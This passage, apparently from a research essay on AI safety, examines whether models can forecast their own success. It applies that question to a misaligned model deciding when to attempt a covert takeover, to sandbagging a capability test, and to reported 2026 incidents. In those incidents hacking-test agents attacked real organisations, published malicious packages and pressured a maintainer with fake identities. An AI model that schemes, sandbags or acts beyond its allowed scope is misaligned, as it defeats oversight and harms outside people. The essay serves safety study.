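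An ECE of 0.56 is very poor. Kale balanced the questions so that right and wrong answers each made up at most 65% of the total. A predictor that always output 50% would therefore have had an ECE of at most 0.15. In a new subject, the trained predictors must have made confident estimates that were often wrong. More training examples didn't help, and predictors trained directly on right and wrong answers did about as badly.

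Part of the reason seems to be that a predictor learns how often the model succeeds on the training data and keeps using that rate on other questions. Yang and colleagues compared estimates with a model's success rate over 100 attempts at each question. They trained probes on one collection of questions and tested them on others. The table shows some of their Brier scores for gpt-oss-20b.

| Probe trained on | Model's success rate there | Score on TriviaQA | Score on SimpleQA | Score on GSM8K |
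|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 65% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 4% | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96% | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

The maths probe was trained almost entirely on successes. Predicting a 96% chance of success for every question would score about 0.85 on SimpleQA and 0.25 on TriviaQA, nearly the same as this probe. The SimpleQA probe made the opposite mistake and predicted failure almost everywhere. The trivia probe did far better on SimpleQA, perhaps because its training data included plenty of both outcomes and it had to learn what separates them. It didn't do so well for every model; for Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.24 on school maths, compared with 0.04 for the probe trained on school maths.

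If agents work the same way, an agent that learned to estimate its odds of success on tasks it usually completes would begin an unfamiliar task overconfident, and one that learned on very hard tasks would begin underconfident.

Simple corrections partly carry over to new kinds of questions. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fitted curves that convert a raw confidence score into a probability of being right. For one small model, the expected calibration error (ECE) on science questions, averaged over ten ways of measuring confidence, was 0.33 without a correction, 0.06 with a curve fitted to science questions and 0.13 with one fitted to trivia. The trivia curve helped less on questions about obscure people and things, where it lowered the average ECE from 0.35 to 0.26, while a curve fitted to the same kind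 of question lowered it to 0.14.

### Confidence trained on mathematics

Training the model itself to state its confidence gives somewhat more encouraging results. Finlay and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with CALIBER, their method that rewards two confidence estimates, one made before reasoning and one after answering. They tested the second estimate, without further training, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The "best rival" column gives the lowest ECE among the other training methods they compared.

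| Model | Test | Success rate | ECE | ECE, best rival | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Mathematics | 78% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 7 billion parameters | GPQA | 38% | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 7 billion parameters | TriviaQA | 63% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 7 billion parameters | SimpleQA | 5% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
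| 30 billion parameters | Mathematics | 82% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 30 billion parameters | GPQA | 58% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 30 billion parameters | TriviaQA | 57% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 30 billion parameters | SimpleQA | 5% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The training clearly helped outside mathematics. A copy of the smaller model that was rewarded only for right answers had an expected calibration error of 0.61 on GPQA and 0.79 on SimpleQA. But on SimpleQA, where a warning would have been most useful, the trained models still stated an average confidence of roughly 35% and 45% while getting one answer in twenty right.

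Good calibration on the training subject was also a poor predictor of calibration on other tests. Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, so that the early estimate had to predict the success of a single answer and the late one had to predict the success rate over many. The swap slightly improved the smaller model's ECE on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but worsened it on SimpleQA, from 0.30 to 0.53, and on the other two tests.

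### New kinds of task

Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model on trivia alone to predict P(IK), its chance of knowing an answer, then tested it on tasks further from the training questions: arithmetic, writing Python functions and guessing the last word of a story. They also trained a version on all four kinds of task. Neither version was trained on school maths problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
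|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.151 | 0.87 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.194 | 0.99 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a story | 0.61 | 0.431 | 0.85 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.164 | 0.88 | 0.109 |
| School maths | 0.62 | 0.200 | 0.75 | 0.121 |

Discrimination sometimes carried over to new tasks even when calibration did not. After training on trivia, the model's estimates separated the sums it would get right from those it would get wrong very well, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. On the stories, it gave low estimates to almost everything. Its calibration errors on new tasks were mostly underconfident, so unfamiliarity doesn't always make a model overconfident.

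Training on four kinds of task improved the model's forecasts for school maths, the only task that stayed unfamiliar, but it also turned those forecasts from mostly underconfident to overconfident. A user who had learned to adjust the first version's estimates upwards would have made the second version's estimates worse by doing the same.

The estimates did respond sensibly to new information. The model's estimate of its chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant encyclopedia article before the question. On school maths problems, correct hints raised its estimates and hints from a different problem lowered them. Wrong but plausible hints partly misled the model. This is a worry for planning, because an agent's own flawed reasoning about a new plan is also a wrong but plausible hint.

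Some of the calibration that carried over may also have come from estimating how hard questions are in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. On trivia questions that only the first model could answer, its average estimate of its chance of answering correctly was 46%, compared with 41% on questions that only the second could answer. The second model's estimates for the two sets differed by about seven points. The estimates therefore depended on what each model itself could answer, but only slightly.

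Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) ran the test closest to real agent work in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. They used a simple statistical formula, separate from the language model, to estimate whether a finished run had succeeded. The formula uses up to 48 measurements based on the run's token probabilities, such as how confidence changed from step to step. They trained it on seven collections of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tool use.

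The general version had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, better than the 0.142 of a version trained on GAIA itself. But the version trained on GAIA had a better Brier score (0.233 compared with 0.245) and a better AUROC (0.69 compared with 0.65). The general version's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%.

Variety in the training tasks mattered a lot. Versions trained on only one family of questions had an ECE of about 0.26 on GAIA. A version trained on multiple-choice exam questions had an ECE of 0.50 on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, where direct training gave 0.03. Like the maths probe, it seems to have carried over a high success rate to questions where that rate doesn't apply.

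The GAIA result is encouraging for people who want to check agents' work. It is weak evidence of whether an agent could forecast its own success, because a different program made the estimates after the run had ended.

### What a one-shot plan adds

In all these experiments, there were many attempts with known outcomes, even if they came from other tasks. An agent with a plan it can try only once has no earlier results for that plan, and it can't correct its estimate afterwards and try again.

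Plans also have many steps, and small errors about each step add up. Suppose that all the steps of a plan must work, that they are independent, and that the agent believes each has a 95% chance when the true figure is 90%:

| Steps | Believed chance of success | True chance of success | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 18 points |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
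| 20 | 36% | 12% | 24 points |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | 7 points |

Slight overconfidence about each step does the most damage in plans of intermediate length. It would hardly matter for a single step, but over ten steps it makes a plan that will probably fail look like a good bet. Over 50 steps, the agent would expect to fail anyway, so the error would probably not change its decision.

Errors about individual steps make the estimate for the whole plan badly wrong only if they are in the same direction. Suppose an agent gives each of ten steps a 95% chance of working, and so gives the plan about a 60% chance. If five of the steps were certain to work and the other five had a 90% chance, the plan's true chance would be 59%, almost exactly what the agent believed. But the errors that researchers have measured in coding agents are in the same direction, towards optimism.

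An agent would need a lot of practice to notice a five-point error in its estimate of how often a step succeeds. If a step really works 90% of the time, the success rate over 100 trials will usually fall between 84% and 96%, so even 100 trials can't rule out 95%. An agent could get the several hundred trials it needs for a routine step such as editing a file, and an unfamiliar plan may consist largely of routine steps. The odds are harder to estimate for the one or two steps it has never tried, and so are the effects of the steps on each other.

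Smooth progress can also mislead an agent. Zhang and colleagues note that an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can spoil everything that follows while the agent remains highly confident in the result. Its confidence at the final step would then not reveal the mistake.

Success is harder to predict when a plan depends on people, because they react to what the agent does. A test suite returns the same result however often an agent runs it on the same code, but a colleague who grants one odd request may look more closely at the next ten, so even a successful step can lower the chance that the next one works. An agent that estimated every step as if the colleague were still unsuspecting would overestimate the whole plan's chance of success. Past results also go out of date as people learn. Rehearsing in a simulation would help with the technical steps, but it would help with predicting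 people only to the extent that the simulated people behave like real ones.

### What people learn from feedback

Research on human judgement gives some reason to expect poor calibration when feedback is scarce. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether they were right. They also have good data and computer models, so feedback isn't the only reason they are well calibrated.

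Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested feedback more directly in *Training for Calibration*. People made 200 probability judgements per session and then received detailed feedback on their calibration. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, much like the results for language models.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that people can trust an expert's intuition only when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had the chance to learn it from prompt, clear feedback. Long projects often don't provide such feedback. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished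 by their predicted date.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect a project to go better than similar projects have gone. The students had surely handed in work late before, but people who are planning tend to focus on the steps of the current project and neglect that record. The usual remedy is to start from how often similar projects succeeded. This also works on models, at least on average, as Fradkin and Krishnan found when they supplied track records. For a truly new plan, it is hard to say which past projects are similar, and an agent could choose the ones that went well.

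Language models may not need feedback in the way that people do. A model can learn from far more outcomes than any forecaster sees in a lifetime, and some of that learning might generalise better than human training does. The transfer experiments so far don't show that it reliably does.

### An overconfident first attempt

In 2023, a contributor to an online forum used this distinction to argue that the first AI to make a serious attempt to take over the world might be one that overestimated its chances. The contributor assumed that AI progress would continue at no more than about five times its recent pace, and that there would be many advanced AIs with different goals, some better than others at judging their own abilities. Before any AI could actually win, one would then wrongly believe that it could. It might also act early to get ahead of a rival with different goals. The contributor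 put the chance of something like this at over 10%, given those assumptions.

On this view, such an AI would be well calibrated about predictions it could easily test, but nothing would make an early one well calibrated about novel dealings with humans. The contributor expected it to be good at manipulating public opinion, where it could see what worked, and worse at fighting a war, which depends on ideas about cause and effect that are hard to test. Both tasks involve people, so the distinction depends on whether the AI gets results to learn from.

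The replies questioned whether an AI could be that clever and still get such an important calculation so wrong. One suggested it was more plausible that an AI would knowingly accept long odds because it liked risk. A reply also argued that training would weed out badly calibrated AIs, for example because they would lose money on the stock market. It suggested that an AI was more likely to make a disastrous mistake in alignment research, where it is very hard to check whether a plan for building a safe successor will work.

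The stock market example supports the original argument more than it rebuts it. Trading gives an AI thousands of bets with quick, clear results, which would teach it to judge trades. The experiments with probes and trained models suggest that part of this skill would carry over to other subjects, but that the AI's confidence there could be much too high or too low.

The replies also pointed out that the number of AIs matters. If each had an independent 2% chance of badly overrating its prospects, the chance that at least one did would be about 10% with five AIs and nearly 100% with 500. Independence is doubtful, though, because AIs trained in similar ways on similar data would probably share many misjudgements. The chance with 500 AIs might therefore be closer to the chance with a handful.

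### Judging research plans with and without results

Research tasks are useful for studying the effect of feedback, because some tests let a model see how its ideas turn out and others don't. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts.

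In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals without seeing any results, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time at maximum effort and 48% at low effort, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree 77% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…* that two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

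The two tests differ in too many ways to show that models judge research well when they can see results and badly when they can't. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts' opinions, since nobody ran the proposed studies to find out which was better. Those opinions were unreliable. Before the researchers discussed their scores, agreement with other researchers was 53%, close to chance. Discussion, and keeping only the scores they felt strongly about, raised it to 68%. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the models never got to discuss and revise their choices. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is also hard to distinguish from guessing.

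Neither test measures how well a model predicts its own results. *TasteVal* scores how well a model uses experiments, which it could do by trying things and reacting quickly, without knowing in advance which would work. In *TASTE*, the model judges proposals that it won't carry out.

Research judgement gets little feedback now, but that may soon change. Developers could train models to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, which is more than any human researcher could work through. Planning an experiment would then be more like forecasting rain, with many past predictions to learn from. To test whether this training also improved one-shot forecasts, researchers could have a trained model state its odds of success before its only attempt at a kind of project excluded from the training.

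## How an error in estimated odds changes the choice between acting and waiting

A misaligned model with a covert plan can carry it out now or wait. An accurate estimate of its odds of success would help it choose, but the experiments on unfamiliar tasks suggest that its estimate for a new plan could be far off. Simple algebra shows when such an error changes the choice.

### The break-even odds

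Suppose the model values success at *S*, waiting at *W*, and being caught at *C*, with *S* > *W* > *C*. *W* includes everything the model expects if it waits, such as whatever it gets from its ordinary work and the chance of a better opportunity later. Suppose also that its developers catch every failed attempt.

If the chance of success is *p*, acting is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*C* on average, so acting is better than waiting when

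*pS* + (1 − *p*)*C* > *W*

Subtracting *C* from both sides and dividing by *S* − *C* gives

*p* > (*W* − *C*) / (*S* − *C*)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of success. If success is worth 1, being caught is worth 0 and waiting is worth 0.5, the break-even chance is 50%. The contract experiment had the same break-even point, although the models were risk averse and required better odds.

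The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a similar choice in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. In a later essay, he gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to live on the run. At those odds, the theft is worth it to her only if having the money and living on the run would improve her life by more than getting caught would worsen it. Liking her job raises *W*, and a dislike of lying and stealing lowers *S*.

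The value of waiting also depends on how long the model expects to keep running. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes an agent that earns a reward at every step until people shut it down. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 1% per step, and the agent values each step's reward 1% less than the previous one's. Its expected total reward is then about half of what it would be with no risk of shutdown. If success removes that risk at no cost, *W* is about 0.5 when *S* is 1.

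These analyses mostly leave out mistaken estimates of the odds. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that the AI's view of its chances is "at least decently well-calibrated", though Carlsmith says this assumption could be relaxed. The *Formal Analysis* paper assumes that an attempt to overpower people always succeeds. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) leaves it to future work to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off.

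### Estimating 77% when the truth is 22%

When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished patches for Kaddour and colleagues, it gave them a 77% chance of working on average, but 22% worked. Suppose a model is equally wrong about a covert plan, with *S* = 1, *C* = 0 and *W* = 0.5. It acts because its estimate is above the break-even point of 50%. It expects a payoff of 0.77 but gets 0.22 on average, less than the 0.5 it would have got by waiting. The figures from coding are only an example, since nobody has measured the error for covert plans.

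The same error can be harmless if waiting or being caught has a different value:

| Being caught (*C*) | Waiting (*W*) | Break-even odds | Choice at 77% | Choice at 22% | Average loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10% | Act | Act | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | Act | Wait | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 75% | Act | Wait | 1.06 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 83% | Wait | Wait | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 90% | Wait | Wait | 0 |

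An error changes the choice only if the break-even point lies between the true odds and the estimate. The loss is largest when the break-even point is just below the estimate, because the model then attempts a task that only much better odds would justify.

Consequences can deter an overconfident model, but they have to be harsher than those that would deter an accurate one. If *W* is 0.5, a model that estimates its chance of success at 77% will wait only if being caught is worth less than about −1.2. A model that estimates it at 99%, Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast before starting work, will wait only if being caught is worth less than −49. Carlsmith points out that an AI able to take over very easily has little reason to consider how bad failure would be. An AI that merely believes success is nearly certain will ignore failure for the same reason.

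Better security lowers a model's true odds of success, but it deters the model only if the model's estimate falls too. If the estimate stays at 77%, the model still makes the attempt, and the security has to stop it. The terminal-task forecasts give some reason to expect estimates to fall, since models lowered their estimates for harder tasks by most of the amount they should have. However, those models could tell from the description how hard a task was, and a model may not know what security it faces.

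Developers could also make waiting more attractive. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes paying misaligned models for their cooperation, for example through a foundation that acts for them. With *S* = 1 and *C* = 0, a model whose true chance of success is 22% should accept any offer worth more than 0.22 to it. If it believes its chance is 77%, it will refuse anything worth less than 0.77. The proposal is mainly aimed at models with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. These models would accept small payments if they knew how poor their odds were.

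Suppose the developers notice only one failed attempt in five, and an unnoticed failure leaves the model as well off as if it had waited. With the original values, a failure is then worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average. An attempt with a 22% chance of success is worth 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.4 = 0.53, slightly more than waiting. The break-even point has dropped from 50% to 17%, so the overconfident model would be right to act. Overconfidence therefore hurts a misaligned model only if its failures have consequences.

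### Optimism and poor discrimination

A model whose estimates are too high on average makes too many attempts. If it knows this, it can subtract the excess, or act only when its estimate is well above the break-even point. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* suggests that future models may learn about this overconfidence from their training data, which will probably include research on it. But a model would need to know how much to subtract. On the coding and terminal tasks, the excess in estimates made before starting ranged from 13 to 77 points depending on the model and the task, and a model wouldn't have a record of past covert plans to help it work out the right figure.

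Subtracting can't fix poor discrimination. Suppose a model comes across 1,000 opportunities, of which 10% would work. It acts on 30% of the ones that would work and 20% of the rest:

| Model | Attempts that work | Attempts that fail | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Acts on 30% of good opportunities and 20% of bad ones | 30 | 180 | 14% |
| Acts on 30% of good opportunities and 2% of bad ones | 30 | 18 | 63% |

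With poor discrimination, six of the model's seven attempts fail, which is only slightly better than acting on every opportunity. When few opportunities would work, even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more failures than successes. To reach the 50% success rate needed to break even, the model would have to be at least nine times as likely to act on a good opportunity as on a bad one, because there are nine times as many bad ones.

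If the model can't try again after being caught, it won't make 210 attempts. Its first attempt has a one-in-seven chance of working, however many opportunities it passes up beforehand.

Suppose the model gave all 210 of these opportunities an 80% chance of success and then learned that only one in seven such plans works. It would lower every estimate to 14%, which is below the break-even point of 50%, and stop acting. That would prevent the 180 failures but also the 30 successes, because lowering every estimate equally doesn't help the model tell which plans would work.

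The coding results suggest that false alarms would be common. Across all the models and methods that Kaddour and colleagues tested, 62% of the estimates for tasks that failed were 70% or higher. A model that acted whenever its estimate reached 70% would have gone ahead with most of the tasks that failed. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced their share from 72% to 45%, which is still high for a plan in which one failure could rule out another attempt.

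A patient model can ignore all but the most promising opportunities, so it may need good discrimination only among its highest estimates. AUROC measures discrimination across all estimates, so a model can score well even if it fails a few of the tasks it rated highest. It can also score poorly despite recognising a few tasks that it is sure to complete. *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?* also applies models' estimates of their success on coding problems to a simplified scenario in which an AI tries to escape its developers' control. Many models did better than chance in this scenario, although the coding problems didn't involve evading anyone.

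### When overconfidence favours waiting

Overconfidence can also make a model wait. If waiting gives it another chance at the same plan, *W* depends partly on the model's estimate of its later odds, and that estimate can be inflated too.

Suppose the only benefit of waiting is the chance to try the same plan later, and being caught or replaced is worth 0. Waiting is then worth *S*, the value of success, times the chance that the model lasts until the later attempt, times the chance that the attempt works. The value of acting now is also multiplied by *S*, so *S* doesn't affect the choice. The model should wait if the chance that it both lasts and succeeds later is higher than its chance of succeeding now.

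According to the forum post *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an AI's chances of success may improve while it waits, but training may change its goals or its developers may replace it with a newer model. The post suggests that the AI would compare how fast its goals change with how fast its chances improve.

In the following example, a model's true chance of success is 40% now and would be 46% next month, but there is a 10% chance that its developers will retrain or replace it before then. Success is worth 1.

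| What the model believes | Odds now | Odds next month | Risk of retraining or replacement | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 40% | 46% | 10% | 0.41 | Wait |
| Both odds are 30 points higher | 70% | 76% | 10% | 0.68 | Act |
| The same, and replacement is unlikely | 70% | 76% | 2% | 0.74 | Wait |
| It will improve quickly | 70% | 95% | 10% | 0.86 | Wait |

Overestimating its odds by 30 points, both now and next month, makes the model act too soon. Waiting still appears to add six points, but the model estimates its present odds at 70% instead of 40%, so it has more to lose if its developers replace it while it waits. If it estimated its present odds at 99%, waiting could add at most one point to that estimate, and a small risk of replacement would be enough to make it act at once.

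Optimism about the future has the opposite effect, because a model that expects to improve quickly or to avoid retraining will value waiting more. In the table, this model is right to wait, but it overestimates what waiting is worth. If its true odds next month were 42%, waiting would be worth 0.38 and acting now would be better, but a model that expected 95% would still wait. It could repeat the mistake every month until its developers replaced it.

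The experiments don't show whether a misaligned model would be more optimistic about its odds now or its odds after months of waiting, because none measured models' estimates of their later odds. High estimates on coding tasks are evidence of optimism about present odds, which by itself favours acting.

The size of the prize matters when acting now means following a different plan from the one the model would follow later. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a model whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make a dozen now, before its developers catch and modify it, or behave well in the hope of joining a later takeover that would yield 10⁷⁰. Waiting is better even if the chance of that is tiny, so overestimating the chance doesn't change the model's choice. A model whose main goal is to make at least one paperclip has much less to gain from a takeover and would probably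 make its dozen now, but overestimating the chance could lead it to wait.

Newer models can also make waiting less valuable. In a fictional scenario from Redwood Research, a misaligned model in 2028 finds several security flaws in its data centre, but none seems worth the risk of getting caught. It never attempts a takeover, and a more capable misaligned model replaces it later that year. If the newer model has different goals, its success may be worth little to the old one. An early model that foresaw this would have a lower *W*, and might reasonably accept odds of success that a model with a longer future would reject.

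Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagreed about how well an AI would choose between acting and waiting. One expected early systems to vary, with some acting too soon and others waiting too long. Another replied that any system with more than about a 5% chance of taking over would probably reason quite well. The first commenter answered that this skill might not extend to decisions about the system's own future, since training might not have selected for that. The distinction is plausible, because a model can practise fixing bugs thousands of times but may never find out whether waiting a month would have been wiser.

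### Aiming for a lower score

A misaligned model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, if a regulation restricted models that scored above a certain level, a model could try to score just below that level. To do that, it has to know how many questions it would get right if it tried.

*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* uses models' estimates of their odds of success on BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems, to simulate models holding back, though none actually did. The researchers calculated what each model would have scored if it had relied on its own estimates while aiming for GPT-4.1's score. They also set an alarm threshold at the score of Llama Scout, the weakest model they tested on these problems.

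Every model fell well below the alarm. Claude Opus 4, for example, would have scored significantly worse than both GPT-4o-mini and Llama Scout. Changing the target made no qualitative difference.

Overconfidence causes this undershooting because a model counts on points it won't get. If it aims to get 50 questions right and attempts 50 that it believes it can answer, but gets 20 of them wrong, it scores 30. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the shortfall would be significant and probably detectable in the models they tested. To notice it, evaluators would still need some idea of what score to expect, and an advanced model scoring below a much weaker one would be an obvious warning.

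The undershooting disappears on tests where the model can answer every question, because a model that believes it can answer them all is then right and loses no points by accident. The researchers cite earlier work by van der Weij and others, in which models hit a target score fairly accurately when they could get everything right. The researchers therefore recommend that tests used for regulation include extremely difficult questions.

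When each model instead aimed for 70% of its own true score, the more capable Claude models tended to come closer to the target. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. These models date from 2025 or earlier and ran with hidden reasoning turned off, so current models may be better at hitting the target.

Knowing about its own bias would help a model sandbag to a target score much more than it would help with a covert plan. To reach the target, the model needs the right total and doesn't have to know which questions it will fail. If it learned that it gets only 60% of the questions it expects to get right, it could allow for that and score close to the target, even if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers therefore suggest giving models as little information as possible about their own performance during such tests. They also warn that sandbagging could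 be very hard to detect if a person who knew the model's record helped it.

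## Whether a misaligned model would know when its plan would fail

A misaligned model that overestimates its odds may act too soon and get caught, which would at least warn people, whereas one that judges its odds well may wait until it can win. People were already arguing about which is more likely before most measurements of models' success estimates existed.

### Waiting like mutineers

One participant in an online discussion of this question separated three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one could take over yet. If all three improve gradually, but AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances before they can take over, an AI that wanted power would wait until an attempt would probably work. The first serious attempt would therefore succeed. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* is about models that wait in this way.

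The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. The participant compared the situation to a mutiny. Sailors who want to seize a ship keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may never see a failed mutiny before a successful one, even if discontent has been growing for months.

A sceptic in the discussion agreed that a failed takeover might not come first, but still expected lesser deceptions. People often deceive each other without waiting until they can take over the world, and the sceptic saw no reason for AIs to be different. The defender of the mutiny argument replied that a company would probably notice an AI stealing from it and shut the AI down, so the AI would have a reason to avoid small crimes too. The defender acknowledged that this reply is weaker for crimes that benefit the AI before anyone notices.

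The sceptic also gave rough odds for different kinds of warning, assuming that abilities grow smoothly and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs could do that much damage. The odds were 95% for lies that do minor damage, 90% for acts comparable to crimes such as embezzlement, 60% for a disaster that would be huge news, and 20% for a failed takeover. Part of their disagreement was that the sceptic thought the smaller incidents would make people much more careful, while the defender expected only a moderate effect.

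Today's coding agents are poor at estimating their chances of success, even on ordinary work. The mutiny argument could still hold, because it requires only that models learn to judge their chances before they are able to take over. Newer models judged their exam answers better than their predecessors did in *Confidence Bench*, so models could still learn this in time.

A model that can wait might also avoid failed attempts without accurate estimates, by acting only when it puts its chance of success near 100%. That wouldn't help a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which gave estimates near 100% for nearly every SWE-bench Pro task and failed most of them.

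### The most overconfident model goes first

The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that the worst AI's judgement matters more than the typical AI's. The title refers to a video game player who charges in before the rest of the team is ready.

In titotal's main simulation, 1,000 AIs secretly plan to attack humanity. Each needs ten years of preparation for a good chance of winning, say 80%. Their estimates of the time needed average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. Most estimates are about right, but the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest estimate, most often after about 3.8 years. In another version, new AIs appear over five years, and the later ones need less preparation time and estimate that time more accurately. The worse forecasters therefore start preparing first, and the median first attack comes after 1.7 years.

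The numbers are invented, as titotal says, and the result depends heavily on how many AIs there are and whether they make the same mistakes. An early attack might also succeed. The table uses titotal's figures, with the added assumption that the chance of winning rises steadily from zero at the start to 80% after ten years.

| Number of AIs | Errors in their estimates | Average time of first attack | Average chance that it succeeds |
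|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Independent | 8.3 years | 66% |
| 10 | Independent | 6.9 years | 55% |
| 1,000 | Independent | 3.5 years | 28% |
| 1,000 | 90% of the variance shared | 8.0 years | 64% |

The first attack will probably fail only if there are many AIs and their errors are mostly independent. If there are three AIs, or a thousand that nearly all make the same mistake, the first attack comes early but still succeeds more often than not.

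The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected suggest that models from different developers share many of their errors. The error they shared was optimism, but the table assumes that the AIs' estimates are right on average. If every AI underestimated the time it needed by several years, even a small group would attack much too early.

An AI might instead allow for its own uncertainty and wait until it was nearly sure of winning. titotal replies that some AIs might wait, but only one has to attack too early, and an AI that valued winning enough might accept million-to-one odds. The argument would also fail if an AI went from harmless to unbeatable very quickly, which titotal considers extremely unlikely. Even a failed attack might not help much, because the AI that was worst at forecasting might also be so incompetent an attacker that people could conclude there was nothing to worry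 about.

### From coding tasks to covert plans

Researchers choose the tasks in a benchmark, but a misaligned model would choose its own plan, probably the one it rated highest. Choosing this way can make a model overestimate its odds even if it isn't optimistic in general. Suppose it considers 20 plans, each with a 40% chance of working, and its estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 59%, so the model will overrate the plan it picks by about 19 points on average. The effect is smaller when some plans really are better than others, because a high estimate is then more likely to reflect a better plan.

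A model that chose its own plan could also stick to steps it had practised, spend weeks preparing, and avoid anything it couldn't assess. The models in Barkan and colleagues' study, which forecast their success on short coding problems, had none of these advantages. The overconfidence gap could therefore be larger or smaller for covert plans than for coding.

A model may also state one estimate and act on another. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence reflected only part of what guided models' choices. A misaligned model might also want its overseers to think it judges its chances poorly. But misstated percentages can't account for all the overconfidence that researchers have found, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred overconfidence from models' actions, without asking them for a number.

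Later models that have read about this research could correct for their optimism, but they would have to keep doing so while carrying out a plan.

A misaligned model may act without estimating its odds of success. If training has rewarded persistence, the model may take whatever step looks useful next, without considering whether the plan will work or what will happen if someone notices. Its calibration then wouldn't affect whether or when it acts. A model might also behave well out of habit in a situation where a more calculating one would see a good opportunity to misbehave.

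### Agents that entered real systems

In 2026, agents attacked real organisations while being tested on their hacking skills. These incidents are the closest thing to evidence from outside the laboratory, although the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered one set of attacks in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations or otherwise went outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

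In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In its own tests, Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The table summarises Anthropic's September account.

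| Model | What it did | What it took the target to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Another competitor's target in a simulated internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
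| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and changed a real company's user records | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read personal data | Part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

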